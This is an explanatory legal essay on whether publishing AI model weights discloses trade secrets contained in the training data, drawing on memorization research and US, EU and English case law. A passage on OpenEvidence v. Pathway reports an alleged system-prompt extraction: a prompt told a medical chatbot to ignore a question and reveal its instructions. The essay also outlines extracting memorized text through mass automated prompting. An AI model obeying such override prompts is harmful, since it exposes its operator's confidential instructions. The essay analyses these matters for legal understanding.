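# When Releasing Model Weights Discloses the Training Data

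## What model weights are, and what disclosure means in law

The weights of an AI model are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine what the model outputs, and training is the process that sets them. Some developers keep their weights private and let customers use the model over the internet. Others publish the weights so that anyone can download, run and modify the model, as Meta has done with Llama and Alibaba with Qwen. This is called an open-weight release. A developer can publish the weights without publishing the training data. But the weights are computed from that data, and researchers have recovered some of it from models, including one entire novel almost word for word. If the data contained somebody's secret, releasing the weights may have disclosed it. Whether it did depends partly on how models store text and partly on what the law means by disclosure.

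### From text to weights

Suppose a coatings firm has a confidential one-page recipe for a paint that protects steel from seawater. The resin, pigment and hardener are ordinary products that every competitor buys. Competitors don't know that the firm adds 3.2 percent of a silane, a compound that helps resin stick to metal, and holds the mix at 60 degrees for forty minutes before adding the hardener. A copy of the page accidentally ends up in the text that an AI developer collects for training.

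A program first cuts all that text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a long calculation that takes a run of tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. At the start, the weights are random, and so are the predictions. The training program runs the calculation on a stretch of real text, compares the prediction with the token that actually followed, and adjusts the weights very slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this for each stretch of text. The training text of a large language model can run to trillions of tokens, according to the US telecommunications agency NTIA. When the program reaches the firm's page, it adjusts the weights so that "60" becomes slightly more likely after "hold the mix at".

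This first stage takes weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts. Developers usually then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data to make it better at, for example, conversation or reading medical scans.

Nobody can open the file of weights after training and find the recipe in it, because each page of text shifted a vast number of weights, and each weight holds the sum of the shifts from all the pages. Lemley and Cooper (2026) observe in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that one can point to the ones and zeros that hold an ordinary text file. Even the people who trained a model typically don't know what it retains or where. The weights also don't have room for all the training data. In 2022 the head of Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable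 Diffusion, described compressing 2 billion images into a file of 2 to 4 gigabytes. That leaves one or two bytes per image, about enough for one or two letters.

Yet some items survive nearly intact. Lemley and Cooper gave Meta's Llama 3.1 70B a short snippet from the opening of the first *Harry Potter* novel and got back a near-exact copy of all 304 pages. When they tried a similar procedure on Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, which was also in the training data, the model made up plausible text instead. So one has to ask whether a particular model contains a particular document, rather than whether models in general contain their training data.

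Researchers distinguish memorization from extraction. A model has memorized a training text if its weights encode information about that particular text. Extraction means prompting the model so that it reproduces a memorized text exactly or almost exactly. A successful extraction is good evidence of memorization, unless a capable model could have predicted the text without memorizing it. A failed extraction is much weaker evidence that the text wasn't memorized, because another prompt might have worked.

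### What a download adds

People who use a hosted chatbot reach the model through a system that the host controls. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) notes that the host can adjust this system to keep memorized text from getting out. The coating recipe could sit in a hosted model for years while an output filter stops it from reaching any customer. Someone who downloads the weights has direct access to the model. The developer may ship filters with it, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls them trivial to disable.

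The downloader can also see every probability that the model computes. Multiplying the probabilities of a passage's tokens gives the model's chance of producing that passage after a given prompt (its generation probability). For a passage of fifty tokens, this is about 60 percent if each token has a probability of 99 percent, and less than one in a quadrillion if each has a probability of 50 percent. A person with the weights can work this out for any passage without waiting for the model to produce it. When a company hosts the model instead, it decides how many of these probabilities to show users. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for programmers, warns that the available settings differ between models, particularly the newer reasoning models. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a user posted an error message refusing token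 probabilities for reasoning models, though the same user still got some from GPT-5.1.

The downloader also chooses how to turn the model's probabilities into text. A program can take the most probable token at every step, which in principle gives the same output each time, or it can draw tokens at random in proportion to their probability, which can produce thousands of different continuations of one prompt. The downloader can repeat either method as often as the hardware allows, with no host to count the queries or close the account.

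Retraining separates open weights from hosted models less clearly than the other differences do, because some hosts sell fine-tuning as a service. Mondaq's *Verbatim recall in LLMs*, a legal commentary, describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's hosted GPT-4o on Haruki Murakami's novels and then got it to reproduce, in some cases, over 80 percent of a book by a different author. A host that learns of this can change the service, but a developer that has published its weights can't. Casper and colleagues contrast a faulty GPT-4o update, which OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, with the company's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded over 3 million times a month and which nobody could now recall.

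Published weights cannot be recalled, which is a particular problem for secrets because extraction methods improve over time. A recipe that nobody can extract on the day of release may be easy to extract two years later.

### Two bodies of law older than the technology

A trade secret is information that has value because it is not generally known or readily ascertainable, and that its holder takes reasonable measures to keep secret. Statutes differ in wording, but the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) reports that the great majority of countries apply conditions of this kind, and the TRIPS Agreement obliges members of the World Trade Organization to protect such information. Trade secrets don't have to be registered. The coating recipe could qualify even though anyone can buy its ingredients, since WIPO gives a secret process for mixing known chemicals as an example. The firm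 doesn't get a monopoly, so a competitor who arrives at 3.2 percent through its own experiments may use and publish the figure. Protection ends once people who work in the field can readily get the recipe.

A duty of confidence binds particular people. The classic English statement is by the judge Megarry (1969), in *Coco v A.N. Clark (Engineers) Ltd*. Coco had designed a moped engine and shown it to a company that planned to manufacture it. The talks broke down, and the company brought out its own moped with his piston in it. Megarry required confidential information, circumstances that put the recipient under an obligation, and an unauthorised use that harms the person who gave the information, though he left open whether harm is always necessary. His proposed test for the obligation was whether a reasonable person in the recipient's position would have realised that the information was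 given in confidence. Coco's own counsel disclaimed any right to stop a company that had simply bought a finished moped, dismantled it and copied it. That would have been reverse engineering, which means studying a lawfully obtained product to work out how it was made.

The duty attaches to the person, so it can continue after the information stops being secret. Megarry accepted that a recipient may not use confidential information as a springboard even after all of it has become public, though he admitted he was puzzled about how an honest recipient could comply. But in *Vestergaard v Bestnet* (2013), the UK Supreme Court held that claims for breach of confidence ultimately rest on conscience, and rejected one against a defendant who had never acquired the secret herself and had not known that the disputed product used it.

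Neither body of law was written with model weights in mind, and neither has a rule for a file that no human can read but that sometimes produces a page of the training text when given the right prompt. One therefore has to infer what "disclosure" means from the purpose of each body of law.

Trade secret law protects an advantage against dishonest competitors until honest ones could easily obtain the information behind it. A release of model weights therefore discloses the recipe if people in the coatings trade could easily extract it, but probably doesn't if extraction would take a year of computing. *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025), a post on a legal scholar's blog, similarly says that the holder of information has arguably failed to take reasonable precautions if users can get it out of an AI by simple prompting, with little time or expense.

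The duty of confidence exists to hold people to the terms on which they accepted information, so whether a developer breached it depends on what the developer knew and did. If it received the recipe under a promise of secrecy and trained on it anyway, a court might find an unauthorised use before anyone had extracted any text from the model, and perhaps before the weights were released. If it collected the page from a public website without knowing the recipe was secret, it may have owed the firm nothing, but the firm could still lose its trade secret.

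### Who can get what back, and at what cost

Every text in the training data moved the weights. Influence therefore can't be the test, or each release would disclose everything that went into the model. The question is who can get what back, and at what cost. Four levels of recoverability give a scale for answering it. No statute or court supplies this ordering. It is a working tool, original to the present inquiry, though it borrows from distinctions that researchers draw. In the case of the coating recipe the levels look like this:

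1. Anyone can get it with ordinary prompts. A boatyard owner who has never heard of the firm asks for a paint that stands up to seawater, and the reply includes the 3.2 percent of silane and the forty-minute hold.
2. A skilled person can get it starting from nothing. Ordinary questions bring only generic advice. But an engineer who holds no part of the page runs several hundred thousand automated prompts through the downloaded model, sorts the outputs by probability, and finds the page among them.
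3. Only someone who already holds part of it can get the rest. A former supplier has the top half of the page, with the ingredients but no quantities. She types it in word for word, and the model continues with the quantities.
4. Nobody can get it, but someone can confirm that it was in the training data. The firm feeds in its complete page and finds that the model gives it a far higher probability than it gives to similar recipes that the model never saw. No prompt brings the page out.

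Researchers also distinguish between starting from nothing and already holding part of the text. As Cooper and Grimmelmann explain, "extractable" memorization usually means text that someone can retrieve with a prompt written without access to the training data. In practice, the distinction depends on the document. The *Harry Potter* experiment needed the opening of the book, but anyone can look that up. A stranger can't look up the top half of a confidential recipe. But if the recipe's heading is a stock phrase that a stranger would guess, and the heading is enough to retrieve the page, then the page counts as something a skilled person can get from nothing.

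The skill needed to extract the recipe also complicates the trade secret question. What matters there is whether coatings chemists have access to the recipe, and few of them know enough machine learning to run the automated search. Someone who does find the recipe may not recognize it. A model that outputs 3.2 percent in one reply may output 2 or 5 in the next, and the boatyard owner cannot tell which figure came from a real recipe.

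*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) found that the lowest level occurs in practice. The study compared the probabilities that Llama 3.1 70B gives to passages from books it trained on with those it gives to comparable text it never saw. For some books, a passage counted as memorized once its probability exceeded about 10<sup>-27</sup>. At a billion attempts a second, a passage at that threshold would take some 30 billion years on average to appear. A result like that would be evidence to the coatings firm that somebody used its page, but not that a competitor could read it. Confirmation can still disclose something useful, though. A rival with three candidate recipes, one of them genuine, might identify the genuine one by comparing the probabilities the model gives them.

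Learned capability is separate from this scale. It is what a model can explain or do because of its training texts, whether or not it can reproduce their wording. Suppose no prompt gets the model to reproduce the firm's page, even for someone who already has half of it. If a chemist says her paint keeps blistering in salt water, the model might still suggest adding a few percent of silane and letting it react before the hardener goes in. She would then have most of what made the page worth guarding, though not the page itself. Conversely, a model might recite the recipe perfectly but give useless advice about a slightly different resin.

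This difference would matter a great deal in copyright law, which protects expression. Trade secret law protects information however it is worded, so the chemist's answer could harm the firm as much as a recital of the page. The answer is also much harder to trace. Casper and colleagues cite research suggesting that language models can infer general knowledge from its component pieces in the training data. The advice about silane might come from the firm's page, from a hundred published papers on adhesion, or from some mixture of them. The source is similarly uncertain with *Sandman Slim*. Llama failed to reproduce the novel but named its hero, whom the prompt hadn't mentioned, and the name could have come from any review of the book.

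## The trade secret test: what counts as readily ascertainable

In principle, a competitor of the coatings firm could always have found the 3.2 percent figure by experiment, and after a release it could also extract the figure from the weights. The narrower question under trade secret law is whether the recipe is "readily ascertainable." Most American statutes use that phrase without defining it, so its meaning has to come from official comments, decided cases and the reasons for the rule.

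### The elements of the test

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, which lets companies bring civil suits, covers almost any business, scientific or technical information, "whether or how stored". A recipe can therefore still qualify when it is stored in model weights that nobody can read. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must have economic value because other people who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily ascertain it through proper means.

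Value is rarely hard to prove. Under the Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition (1995), the American Law Institute's summary of the case law, the information need only give an advantage that is more than trivial. It is harder to show adequate secrecy measures. Almost every state has adopted some form of the *Uniform Trade Secrets Act* (National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, 1985). According to its official comment, such measures include telling employees that a secret exists and limiting access to those who need it, and courts don't require extreme or unduly expensive precautions. A firm whose supplier leaked the page in breach of a confidentiality agreement therefore has a much stronger claim than a firm that left the page on a public web server.

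The test also depends on who could ascertain the information. In 2016 Congress changed the federal definition to refer to another person who can obtain economic value from the information, instead of "the public". Under the comment to the uniform act, for example, a method of casting metal is not a trade secret if foundries know it well, even if the public has never heard of it. Conversely, a machine learning researcher who extracts the recipe doesn't make it known in the coatings trade just by extracting it.

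The comment says that information is readily ascertainable if it is available in trade journals, reference books or other published materials, and that competitors can often copy a product as soon as it goes on sale. But if reverse engineering is "lengthy and expensive", the person who manages it can have a trade secret of their own in the result. The Restatement similarly preserves protection if examining a product would be "difficult, costly, or time-consuming". It also says that a merely theoretical route, such as piecing a secret together from scattered references in published materials, doesn't defeat a claim against a wrongdoer.

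California left "readily ascertainable" out of its definition of a trade secret when it adopted the uniform act in 1984. Graves traces the omission to lawyers who found the phrase too vague (*What Is Ready Ascertainability?*, 2025). One asked whether it meant six months of research by one trained person or a week's work by a large corporation's research department. Defendants in California can still argue that information was readily ascertainable, but they have to prove it, and an appeal court suggested in 1991 that they must have actually used the public sources. Graves thinks that decision was wrong, and the state's model jury instruction doesn't follow it.

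Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016), the question is whether the information is generally known or "readily accessible" within the circles that normally deal with that kind of information. The wording differs from the American phrase, but the inquiry for the recipe would look much the same, since it would also depend on what people in the coatings trade could get and how easily.

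### Why the law allows reverse engineering

The US Supreme Court gave the classic account in *Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron Corp.* (1974). Harshaw, a division of Kewanee, had spent 17 years and over a million dollars learning to grow 17-inch crystals for radiation detectors. Some of its employees, who had signed confidentiality agreements, left and formed or joined Bicron, which grew a 17-inch crystal within nine months of its founding. The trial court barred the former employees from using 20 of the 40 secrets Harshaw claimed.

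Harshaw could have applied for patents, which then lasted 17 years and required the inventor to publish the invention. An appeal court held that Ohio therefore could not protect the same kind of invention indefinitely without publication. The Supreme Court disagreed because trade secret protection is much weaker. A patent binds even people who make the same discovery independently, while a trade secret leaves competitors free to invent the thing themselves or to buy the product and work backward. The Court compared patent law to a barrier and trade secret law to a sieve, and concluded that inventors with a clearly patentable invention would still choose a patent.

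That argument would have been much harder to make if Ohio had forbidden reverse engineering, because the owner would have had something close to a patent that never expired. Justice Douglas, dissenting, thought the injunction against the former employees already came too close to such a patent. The federal statute now expressly excludes reverse engineering and independent derivation from "improper means".

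Reverse engineering can matter in two ways, and Graves complains that courts often confuse them. A competitor who actually reverse engineers the information isn't liable, however long it took. But if reverse engineering it would be easy for anyone in the trade, the information isn't a secret, and even someone who stole it may escape liability. Suppose a former employee sells the coating recipe to a rival, and the rival's lawyers then discover that it could have been extracted from a released model in an afternoon. Nevada's Supreme Court held in 2018 that a defendant who used improper means may still show that the information was readily ascertainable. A Texas court, applying older law, had said in 2012 that the test is how the defendant actually got the information, not how he could have.

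Graves would reserve "readily ascertainable" for information that people can collect from several public sources, and treat the study of products separately. That would be tidier, but many courts use the phrase for both, and the comment to the uniform act discusses both together. Model weights don't fit neatly in either category, because they are a product that anyone can examine and are also derived from other people's documents.

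This causes a problem for the engineer who finds the recipe by running several hundred thousand prompts. She would not be liable if she had found it by analysing a tin of the firm's paint. But the firm never sold the model, and its page got into the training data by accident. Under the U.S. Code, someone who learns a trade secret through accident or mistake can be liable for using it if, before she materially changed her position, she knew or had reason to know that it was a trade secret and had been acquired that way. An extracted page that carries the firm's name and the word "confidential" would give her reason to know. The firm might lose that argument if its own carelessness caused the accident.

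A release could also weaken the firm's remedies against a thief. Under the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, an injunction should last only long enough to cancel the thief's head start over honest competitors. If honest competitors would have needed three years to work out the recipe and a released model cuts that to three months, the injunction should be correspondingly shorter.

### Time, cost and skill

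Graves collected nearly all the available American cases that discuss ready ascertainability. A few of them put numbers on it.

| Information | What getting it would take | Secret? |
|---|---|---|
| Animal feed supplement (South Dakota, 1997) | 20 minutes with a microscope, or at most five days of chemical analysis for about $27 | No |
| Cooked bacon bits (Nebraska, 1971) | 8 to 10 hours by one account, under a week by another | No |
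| Metal seals (Connecticut, 1976) | A few months, with experienced toolmakers | No |
| Product design (Michigan, 1974) | 30 hours to 4 months, starting from a product that was hard to obtain | Yes |
| Circuit schematics (California, 2016) | Tracing thousands of connections with a multimeter | Yes |
| Servo motor data (Indiana, 2004) | At least 1,892 hours, spread over more than seven years | Yes |

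No cut-off fits these results. The metal seals didn't count as secret despite a few months of work, but a design that might have taken only 30 hours did. Differences between the cases explain some of the spread. The three cases from the 1970s predate the uniform act. The Indiana figure measures what the owner spent on compiling the data, which isn't necessarily what a copier would spend. The Michigan court relied partly on the difficulty of obtaining the product, which doesn't arise with a model that anyone can download. Graves also points out that the statutes contain no instruction to count hours.

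A court deciding how hard it is to extract a recipe from a model would probably hear competing experts, as happened in an Arkansas case about an industrial lubricant. One expert said the blend could be worked out cheaply within hours, while another said it would take days or weeks and cost much more. The appeals court held that the judge should not have decided the case for the defendant without a trial.

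The cases offer less guidance on skill. The Connecticut court counted experienced toolmakers among the means available to the defendants, and the South Dakota court accepted what a microscopist could do. Neither court seems to have asked whether the competitor's own staff had the training. By that logic, a coatings company can hire machine learning expertise, and the question becomes how much the consultant and the computing would cost.

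I expect the bigger obstacle is knowing where to look. A company that buys a rival's feed supplement already knows it has a formula worth analysing, but a company that downloads a general language model has no particular reason to think it contains a competitor's recipe.

Similarly, under the Restatement, the owner can still sue even if the secret could be extracted from public materials, as long as the wrongdoer is unlikely to come across them.

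On this reading, a recipe that the model gives in reply to ordinary prompts is no longer secret once people in the trade use the model. If a skilled person can extract the recipe without already having any of it, it may or may not still be secret, depending on how much the extraction costs. If only someone who already has half the page can get the rest, the trade as a whole still can't readily ascertain the recipe. The same is true if people can only confirm that the page was in the training data, unless there are so few plausible recipes that they can find the right one by testing each.

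### Information rather than wording

Trade secret law, unlike copyright, protects information however it is worded. Under the Restatement, a person is liable for using any substantial portion of a secret, even in modified form, if the result derives substantially from it. A rival who learned the recipe from a stolen page couldn't avoid liability by changing the silane to 3 percent and the hold to thirty-five minutes.

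The same goes for disclosure. It includes any conduct that enables another person to learn the secret, and the Restatement mentions selling goods from which someone can obtain it. A model that explains the recipe in its own words would enable someone to learn it, just as a model that recites the page would. So a release could count as a disclosure even if extraction is hard enough that the recipe remains secret from most of the trade. The developer would be liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that it was disclosing something wrongfully.

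This protection doesn't apply if the secret contributed so little that the defendant's process really derives from other sources, because the defendant then hasn't used the secret. A developer can say that its model's advice about silane came from published papers, and the firm would have to prove otherwise. Courts may infer use when a defendant knew the secret and made a substantially similar product. Confirming that the page was in the training data would partly support that inference, but the developer could reply that nobody on its staff had ever read the page.

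A firm can lose part of a trade secret and keep the rest. The European Union's directive protects information that is secret "as a body or in the precise configuration and assembly of its components", and American law also protects secret combinations of familiar elements. If the model reveals the 3.2 percent but not the forty-minute hold, the firm loses protection for the percentage but may keep it for the combination. In a 1979 Minnesota case, some of the plaintiff's information appeared in printouts from government agencies, but the court still protected the plaintiff's more detailed version.

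Combination claims are also easy to abuse. Graves describes companies that list whatever features their product shares with a competitor's, leave out the differences, and call the list a trade secret. The South Dakota feed supplement was a combination of well-known ingredients, and it got no protection. The coatings firm would need to show that the silane and the hold work together and that the hold isn't obvious once a chemist knows about the silane.

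### Taking public records in bulk

*Compulife v. Newman* is about as far as courts have extended the idea that public parts can form a secret whole. Compulife sells life insurance quotes from a database, and anyone could look up individual quotes free on a website. A bot run for its competitors collected millions of them, and Compulife alleged that the competitors used the data to generate quotes on their own sites. The trial judge first ruled that public quotes couldn't support a trade secret claim, but the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit disagreed in 2020. According to Crowell & Moring's *Eleventh Circuit Solidifies Protection of Trade Secrets* (2020), the court thought that looking up quotes by hand would hardly ever be improper, but that using a bot to take more than anyone could feasibly collect by hand might be.

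The court compared the bot to aerial photography. In a 1970 case, a court had held that flying over a half-built DuPont plant to learn its layout was improper, although flying is legal. When *Compulife* went back to the trial court, the judge found that the scraping was misappropriation and awarded compensatory and punitive damages. The appeals court upheld the misappropriation finding in 2024. The website had no user agreement at the time, as Proskauer's *Court Rules That Scraping of Public Data by Competitor Constitutes Trade Secret* (2024) notes, so the finding didn't depend on a broken contract.

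*Compulife* helps a company whose database went into a model's training data, because a model that reproduces a few hundred records hasn't necessarily disclosed the whole database. It is less clear that the case makes automated extraction improper. Hundreds of thousands of prompts yield more than anyone could collect by hand, but the bot in *Compulife* collected quotes from a database that the plaintiff was still running and that returned them one query at a time. Someone who has downloaded a model runs the prompts on her own copy, which the developer invited her to take, and that looks much more like taking apart a product she bought.

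### Do AI tools make more things readily ascertainable?

If the test is the time, money and skill needed to get information, better tools should leave less information protected. Gershenson and Pope (2026) argue in *Will AI Upend IP?* that AI is already unsettling old assumptions about what people can readily ascertain. Expectations have changed quickly. In *OpenEvidence v. Pathway*, Hrdy recalls asking a panel of trade secret specialists in 2023 whether anyone could reverse engineer ChatGPT, and several laughed. By early 2025, OpenAI was accusing the Chinese company DeepSeek of using ChatGPT's outputs to develop a competing model.

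The argument is right in principle. Courts disregard merely theoretical possibilities, and piecing the coating recipe together from a hundred scattered papers was once one of them, but a model that can read all hundred in a few minutes makes it practical. A defendant would still have to show that the tools available at the time could produce this recipe at modest cost and that a chemist would recognize the answer. Saying that AI is powerful isn't enough. If the model's figure changes from one reply to the next, someone still has to find the right one by mixing the paint and leaving test panels in salt water.

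To show that the recipe was easy to work out independently, the defendant would also need to use a model that had not been trained on it. If a model trained on the firm's page produces 3.2 percent, that may show only that the page leaked. The leak could itself destroy the secret, much as posting the page online could, but that is a separate argument that depends on the release.

Juries may not be receptive to these arguments. *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* reports research suggesting that judges and jurors are more likely to find misappropriation when the defendant used AI to get the information.

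### Can a licence keep a published secret alive?

A developer might publish the weights under a licence that forbids users to extract training data, then argue that the recipe is still secret. The statutory test is whether people can ascertain the information through *proper* means, and the developer would argue that no proper means exist if everyone who downloads the model has promised not to extract anything.

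European and American law give this some support. The European Union's directive allows people to take apart and test a product only if they have no legally valid duty that limits their acquiring the secret. According to its preamble, a contract can rule out reverse engineering, though national law may restrict such contracts. In 2020 a federal court in Utah held that a buyer's ability to license equipment schematics didn't make them readily ascertainable, because the licence restricted what the buyer could do with them.

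Under California's statute, by contrast, reverse engineering "alone" is not improper means. In *Aqua Connect v. Code Rebel*, a company had allegedly reverse engineered a program in breach of the user licence and released a competing product, but the court dismissed the trade secret claim. Littler's *California Court Finds Obtaining Trade Secrets Through Reverse Engineering* reports that the court relied on an earlier opinion by Justice Moreno, who wrote that a company could not use a consumer form contract to rewrite the statutory definition. The owner of the reverse engineered software may still be able to sue for breach of contract.

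For open weights, the California view seems closer to the facts. A contract can keep information among ten identified customers, but a licence attached to a file that millions of people download binds, at most, the people who accept it. If one of them extracts the recipe and passes it on, the developer has a claim against that person. But under the Restatement, a recipient who has no notice of the breach of confidence isn't liable for using the secret. Calling something a trade secret in an agreement also doesn't settle whether it is one. The licence might help to show that the developer took reasonable measures, but it doesn't make the recipe harder to extract.

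### OpenEvidence v. Pathway

A lawsuit filed in Massachusetts in February 2025 could have tested several of these points together. OpenEvidence, which runs a medical chatbot, accused a Canadian company, Pathway Medical, of extracting the chatbot's system prompt, the standing instructions that a host gives a model before the user types anything. According to the complaint, the public got two questions a week, and Pathway used someone else's medical identification number to get the unlimited access reserved for professionals. One of Pathway's alleged prompts asked about a drug's side effects, then told the chatbot to ignore that question and asked for the system prompt. OpenEvidence's terms of use prohibited reverse engineering.

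Hrdy thought the case would look strong at first but raised several doubts. If a few well-chosen questions could extract the system prompt, it might have been readily ascertainable all along. She also doubted that terms of use nobody negotiates would impose a duty of confidence on ordinary users, even if the terms were enforceable as a contract. It also remained unclear whether prompting a model is more like taking apart a product bought in a shop or hacking into a computer.

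The court never answered this question. Doximity, which OpenEvidence had also sued, bought Pathway, and the case against Pathway was over by late October 2025, although the suit against Doximity was still going then. Even a ruling for OpenEvidence might have had little bearing on released weights, because the complaint relied on a false identity and on access to a service that OpenEvidence controlled. Someone who downloads a model and prompts it at home needs neither.

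## What courts and patent offices decided about software, chips and products that can be taken apart

Someone who studies a downloaded model is in much the same position as someone who buys a machine and takes it apart. Courts have decided cases about such buyers for decades, and in several of them the product contained the seller's secret in a form no human could read.

Software offers the closest comparison. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler translates it into object code, the numbers that a computer runs. Suppose the coatings firm had built its recipe into a mixing machine and sold the machine to shipyards. One line of the source code might hold the tank at 60 degrees for 40 minutes, with a comment explaining that the silane needs time to react. The compiler discards the comment and the programmer's names for things, but it keeps the 60 and the 40 because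 the machine wouldn't work without them. A decompiler can turn the object code back into something like source code, but a person then has to work out what each part is for, which may take an afternoon or several years.

### Selling a program while keeping its source code secret

A North Carolina appeals court faced almost this situation in *Barr-Mullin, Inc. v. Douglas M. Browning and Primavera Systems, Ltd* (1993). Barr-Mullin sold machinery with memory chips that held only the object code of its COMPU-RIP software. Browning helped write the software and had access to its source code before he resigned. When Barr-Mullin sued over a competing product called LumberScan, he argued that COMPU-RIP was no longer a secret because he had reconstructed its source code by reverse engineering.

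The court replied that Barr-Mullin didn't have to prove reverse engineering impossible, only that it wouldn't readily yield the secret. Two experts had sworn that nobody could make meaningful changes to the software from the object code alone, and the company had spent eight person-years writing it. That was enough for a preliminary injunction. But the court ruled on sworn statements before any trial, and the opinion mentions no test of how long a competent stranger would have needed to extract the secret.

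Data General made minicomputers and a program, MV/ADEX, that diagnosed faults in them. It refused to license the program to Grumman, a rival repair company. According to the First Circuit's *Data General v. Grumman Systems* (1994), Grumman got copies from former Data General employees who had broken their agreements by taking copies with them, and from customers' sites where Data General's engineers had left them. A jury awarded Data General about $27.4 million.

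In *Data General Corporation v. Grumman Systems Support Corporation*, trial judge Walter Skinner of the District of Massachusetts explained that distributing Data General's program hadn't given its secrets away. Customers could run the program but couldn't discover the secrets, because object code is "essentially unintelligible to humans". Grumman objected that Data General had never produced the source code in court. Skinner answered that the jury could infer that secrets existed from evidence that included Grumman's inability to write comparable software. The appeals court upheld the result except on a minor point about damages.

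Neither of Skinner's reasons applies well to weights. Humans can't read weights either, but they don't have to, because the model produces readable text. A competitor's failure to build an equally good model is evidence that the developer has secret methods, but not that one particular page can be recovered from the weights.

The Fourth Circuit's *Trandes Corporation v. Guy F. Atkinson Company* (1993) is more useful, because the court considered separately whether the source code and the object code were secret. Trandes had written a program for surveying subway tunnels and had licensed only two complete copies, to customers who promised not to copy them or pass them on. One customer, Washington's transit authority, gave the program to Atkinson, a construction contractor, anyway. Atkinson altered the program to make itself look like an authorized user.

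The source code was plainly secret because Trandes had never released it. The court found the object code a harder question but decided that it was secret too. Anyone with a copy could have sold much the same surveying services as Trandes, and Trandes had protected the copies with passwords and promises of secrecy. The judges called these facts unusual. They wrote in a footnote that a company ordinarily distributes its object code freely and keeps only the source code secret, in which case it can't claim the object code as a trade secret.

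Once a developer openly releases a model's weights, the weights are no longer secret. The training documents may still be secret, as long as people can't readily recover them from the weights.

Trandes also claimed its engineering formulas as trade secrets, but lost that claim because it never described them. When a lawyer at trial asked the company's president which formulas were unique to him, he said he didn't want to answer because they were confidential. The Fourth Circuit held that a jury couldn't tell undescribed formulas apart from general knowledge in the trade, and noted that judges have ways of keeping such evidence private. The coatings firm would likewise have to tell the court what its recipe is, even if it could prove that the developer had trained on its files.

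### The pie and the recipe

Skinner thought that someone who wrongly obtained a program containing another's secret could be liable for running it, even if they never understood how it worked. In *Silvaco Data Sys. v. Intel Corp* (2010), where the customer had bought the program on the open market, the California Court of Appeal took a much narrower view of when running a program counts as using a secret it contains.

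Silvaco, which made software for designing electronic circuits, won an injunction against a competitor that it accused of building stolen source code into a rival product. It then sued the competitor's customers, including Intel. Sunstein's *Overzealous Trade Secret Plaintiff Gets His Just Desserts*, a law firm's account of the case, explains that the statute forbids wrongfully acquiring, disclosing or using a secret. Intel had only ever had the object code, so it had not acquired the source code and couldn't have disclosed it. The remaining question was whether Intel had used the source code. Silvaco argued that running the object code counted as use, because it incorporated the same information as the source code.

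The court compared the source code to a recipe and the object code to a pie. A baker who follows a stolen recipe uses it, but a customer who eats the pie doesn't, even if he knows that somebody has accused the baker of theft. Silvaco had conceded that nobody could learn the source code from the object code, which the court said "could not, in short, impart knowledge of the trade secret". The judges also worried that a contrary rule would expose every buyer of software to lawsuits over code they had never seen. IPKat's *Trade Secrets à la Mode* (2010) reports that the court affirmed the judgment for Intel.

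The California judges sharply criticized Skinner's reasoning, but the two results conflict less than that criticism suggests. Grumman took a program that its owner had kept from competitors, so the program itself was part of what Grumman misappropriated. Intel bought a program that anyone could buy, and the only secret was its source code. A person who downloads published weights is in a position closer to Intel's than to Grumman's.

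The pie analogy needs some adjustment to fit a model. The developer's training methods and choice of data are like the recipe, while the coatings firm's page is more like one ingredient among millions. A user who asks the model for a wedding speech is like someone eating the pie. Under the court's reasoning, that user has not used the firm's secret, even though training on the page slightly changed the weights that produced the speech, because the speech reveals nothing about silane. But a user has learned the secret if the model gives them the 3.2 percent figure.

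A model's developer can't count on a concession like Silvaco's. The object code revealed none of its source code to any customer, whereas a model may reveal some pages of its training data and not others, and may reveal them to only some users. The developer is also in a weaker position than Intel, which never had the source code. The developer had the firm's page on its own servers, whether or not an employee ever opened it.

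### A coin mechanism and a car key

American courts ask how hard it would have been to discover the secret. In *Mars UK Ltd v Teknowledge Ltd* (1999), Robin Jacob, a judge of the England and Wales High Court, thought the difficulty made no difference once the product was on sale.

Mars made mechanisms that recognize coins in vending machines. Its Cashflow model measured each coin electrically and compared the results with ranges stored on a chip. Finding the right ranges for a country's coins took a lot of experimentation. Mars encrypted the chip's contents, knowing that this would make them difficult but not impossible to get at. Teknowledge, a small company in Leicester, broke the encryption, which nobody else had managed, so that it could update the machines for new coins.

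Mars claimed breach of confidence, arguing that anyone who came across encryption in a machine was on notice that the contents were confidential. Jacob rejected this. He held that the information wasn't confidential, because anyone could buy a Cashflow and anyone with the skills could decrypt it. It was "neither here nor there" that few people had the skills, since others could learn them or hire someone who had. Encryption showed that the maker didn't want the buyer to look, but it didn't put him under a duty of confidence. Jacob thought that even an express notice probably wouldn't have overridden the buyer's right to find out how his own machine worked.

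On this view, it hardly matters that few coatings chemists could extract the recipe from published weights themselves. But Jacob was applying the law of confidence before Europe adopted its trade secrets directive, and the directive's "readily accessible" test leaves more room to argue that difficulty matters. He also said that a person who stole the unencrypted information directly from Mars, and so avoided having to decrypt it, would still be liable. Mars still won the case on copyright and database right, because Teknowledge had copied its software and coin data and had no defence to those claims.

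One of the arguments that Jacob dismissed would be stronger against someone who extracts a page from a model. Mars relied on an earlier case in which Lord Goff, a senior judge, gave the example of an electric fan blowing an obviously confidential document out of a window into a crowded street. A passer-by who picks it up may owe its owner a duty of confidence, even though the two are strangers. Jacob said that a Cashflow was nothing like that, because Mars meant its customers to have the machine and nothing on it was marked confidential. An engineer who extracts a page marked confidential from the coatings firm's model looks much more like the passer-by, because the firm never meant anybody to have the model.

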